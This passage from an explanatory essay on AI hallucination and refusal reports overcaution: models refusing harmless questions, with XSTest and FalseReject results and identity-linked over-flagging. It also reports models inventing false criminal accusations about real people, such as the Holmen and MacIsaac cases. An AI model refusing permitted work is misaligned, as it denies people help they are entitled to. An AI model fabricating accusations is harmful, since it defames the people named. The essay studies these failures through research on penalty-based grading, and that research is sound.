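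The constitution describes something close to an expected-cost rule. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because little harm could result. The hard constraints avoid the problem that infinite costs create when every option is risky. They restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing.

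Anthropic's hard constraints don't include insults or false accusations, but the constitution tells Claude to maintain basic dignity towards users and to ignore a business customer's instructions to demean them. This rule protects users, so other people Claude writes about have to rely on its honesty and its weighing of harm to third parties.

A flat ban on false accusations wouldn't work anyway, because a model can't reliably detect when it is inventing a conviction. A developer can instead ban something checkable, such as attributing a crime to a private person without a retrieved source. ChatGPT's web search may already have some of this effect, and noyb concedes that it might make the story about Holmen less likely to recur. But having a source doesn't guarantee that the model's claim is accurate. Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*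 reports that the fiddler sued over an AI summary above Google search results that he said falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He later dropped the suit.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The model could have safely answered Holmen's question by saying it had no information about him. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such answers are scarce because of how developers grade models. Most popular tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never scores worse. Developers use these scores to choose data and methods, so they end up selecting models that guess.

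The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also explains where the false answers come from. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, can't be inferred from other facts, and many facts about private people are of this kind. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

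Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*, guessing pays only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90 percent. When the penalty is stated, a test can check whether a model becomes more careful as the penalty increases.

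This would discourage many invented biographies, but it would penalize every wrong answer equally. With *L* at 9, wrongly calling Holmen a fisherman carries the same penalty as wrongly calling him a murderer. If the penalty for a false accusation is 10,000, a model should accuse someone only when it is at least 99.99 percent confident, but applying that threshold to every claim would leave it able to say almost nothing.

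Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and they state the penalty in the question partly to avoid having to judge severity. But the severity of a false accusation depends on the answer. A developer can't tell from the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" whether a wrong answer will misstate his job or accuse him of murder. The penalty would have to depend on the claim the model is about to make.

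### Whether models follow stated costs

Stating costs in a prompt is useful only if models act on them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, two with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with 32 or 70 billion. The models read descriptions of 768 patients and rated each patient's diabetes risk as high or low. The prompt gave a ratio for how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. The study used 11 ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, and three phrasings.

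A model should lean further towards "high" as the stated cost of a missed case rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and further towards "low" as the stated cost of a false alarm rises. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing did both and responded in a consistent order across the ratios. These were the two larger models with the original phrasing, and both failed when the researchers reworded the sentence. One of them moved towards "low" as the stated cost of missed cases rose. In most of the failures, a bigger number moved the answers in the same direction whichever error it described.

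Liu and colleagues could recover from every model's internal signals which error the prompt had called worse, but this information mostly didn't affect the models' decisions. The two passes are also weaker than they sound, since the tests checked only direction and order, not whether a ratio of 20 had a suitably larger effect than a ratio of 2. The models date from 2024 and didn't reason step by step before answering, and the task concerned diabetes risk, which is very different from insult.

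Stronger models have done somewhat better, but not well. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models of the time exam-style questions with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99 percent sure. The models typically declined to answer less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent wrong. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 4,326 obscure facts. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by never answering. The two studies may differ because of their questions, since not knowing an obscure date is probably easier to notice than a mistake in algebra.

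A rise in refusals can also mislead. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, added one line telling 12 small open models to reply with an answer or "I abstain". This raised the share of refusals from 20 to 91 percent, but raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent then changed the share by less than one point. The models were reacting to the option to abstain rather than to the required confidence.

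Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of the chance that the model's answer was right. This is the language-model version of ex post adjustment. It worked well at a threshold of 50 percent when the correction was learned from similar questions. When the correction was learned from one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75 percent than never answering.

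### Penalties during training

Mohamadi and colleagues got better results by building the penalty into training. For puzzles with checkable answers, a developer can set the reward directly, without human comparisons, at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a mistake. With *λ* at 1, a small model's errors fell from about 15 percent to under 2 percent. The model declined about 60 percent of the hard puzzles but only about 10 percent of the easy ones, so it had learned to some extent which puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

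At a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering anything. A penalty of 10,000 would presumably have the same effect, which makes it hard to train a model with the ratio that a grave insult may call for. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly. These experiments penalized every mistake equally, as does Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

### Costs that differ by question

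*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate cost for a wrong answer to each question. Its 15,000 questions cover subjects such as medicine, law and coding, and half have no proper answer because information is missing or a premise is false. Language models ranked the mistakes by how bad their consequences would be. On a sample of 1,500 questions, this ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of 25 people, which is decent but leaves room for serious disagreements. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a needless refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer carries a penalty based on the models' ranking.

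The table shows three of the 20 models, tested without extended reasoning. The share of needless refusals follows from the published answer rates:

| Model | Answerable questions: correct (%) | Answerable questions: refused (%) | Unanswerable questions: refused (%) | Utility score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8 | 14.1 | 79.6 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0 | 2.7 | 62.4 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7 | 22.7 | 91.9 | 0.823 |

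GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than its predecessor but scored slightly lower because it also answered many that it should have refused. Turning on extended reasoning similarly led four other models to give more correct answers but fewer justified refusals.

Lei and colleagues also asked four models to assess the risk of each question before answering. This raised the utility score by 0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.10 for MiMo V2.5, but barely raised it for GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus. Simply reminding the models that they could refuse raised all four scores, by 0.07 to 0.13. This is the closest thing to a test of current models, but the prompt named no numerical costs, so the results can't show whether the models would respond correctly to a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

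The benchmark still assigns costs by question, so its costs couldn't distinguish getting Holmen's job wrong from falsely calling him a murderer. The ranking of models also depends on the penalty for a needless refusal. It was fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upwards, where cautious models lose their advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused nearly a quarter of the questions it could have answered, and whether that counts as prudent depends on who is asking and about what.

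### Refusing harmless questions

A developer who raises the penalty for insults without also penalizing refusals will get a model that avoids sensitive subjects. This over-refusal can itself cause dignitary harm. A gay teenager who asks an ordinary question about gay history and gets a warning about harmful content learns that the software treats people like him as a hazard. Removing a religion's clothing from a photo app's tags causes the same kind of harm.

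Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones for a test called *XSTest*, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Llama 2 refused 38 percent outright and another 22 percent in part. Newer models have generally improved, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, still found needless refusals when they tested 29 leading models on harmless prompts in 44 sensitive categories.

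The filters that companies put around their models can add to the problem. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) tested five moderation services on text about nine identity groups. The services wrongly flagged text about identity more often than other text, and the reasons followed stereotypes. They tended to mistake writing about disability for self-harm content, and writing about non-Christian religions for hate or violence.

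The expected-cost rule can account for refusals that degrade the person asking if the developer includes that harm in the cost of refusing. In the gorilla example, a blank cost 0.1, so the highest acceptable probability of an insult was one in 100,000. A degrading refusal might cost 10, which would raise that limit to one in 1,000. The model should therefore be more willing to answer a Muslim user's question about Islam than an idle request for a joke about Muslims, even if the risk of saying something demeaning is similar.

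Models also have better options than a full answer or none. In 2025, OpenAI described safe-completions, a method that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within the company's rules and penalises serious violations more than slight ones. A model asked about a private person can report what it found and leave out an unsupported accusation. If the question is about a religion's wedding customs, it can describe the ceremony and say which details vary.

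Average refusal rates don't show whether this works equally well for all groups. A developer can write pairs of questions that differ only in the group they mention, such as what Lutherans believe about divorce and what Muslims believe about divorce, and count refusals and insults separately for each group. If the model refuses the question about Muslims more often, the effort to make it safe has harmed the people it was supposed to protect.
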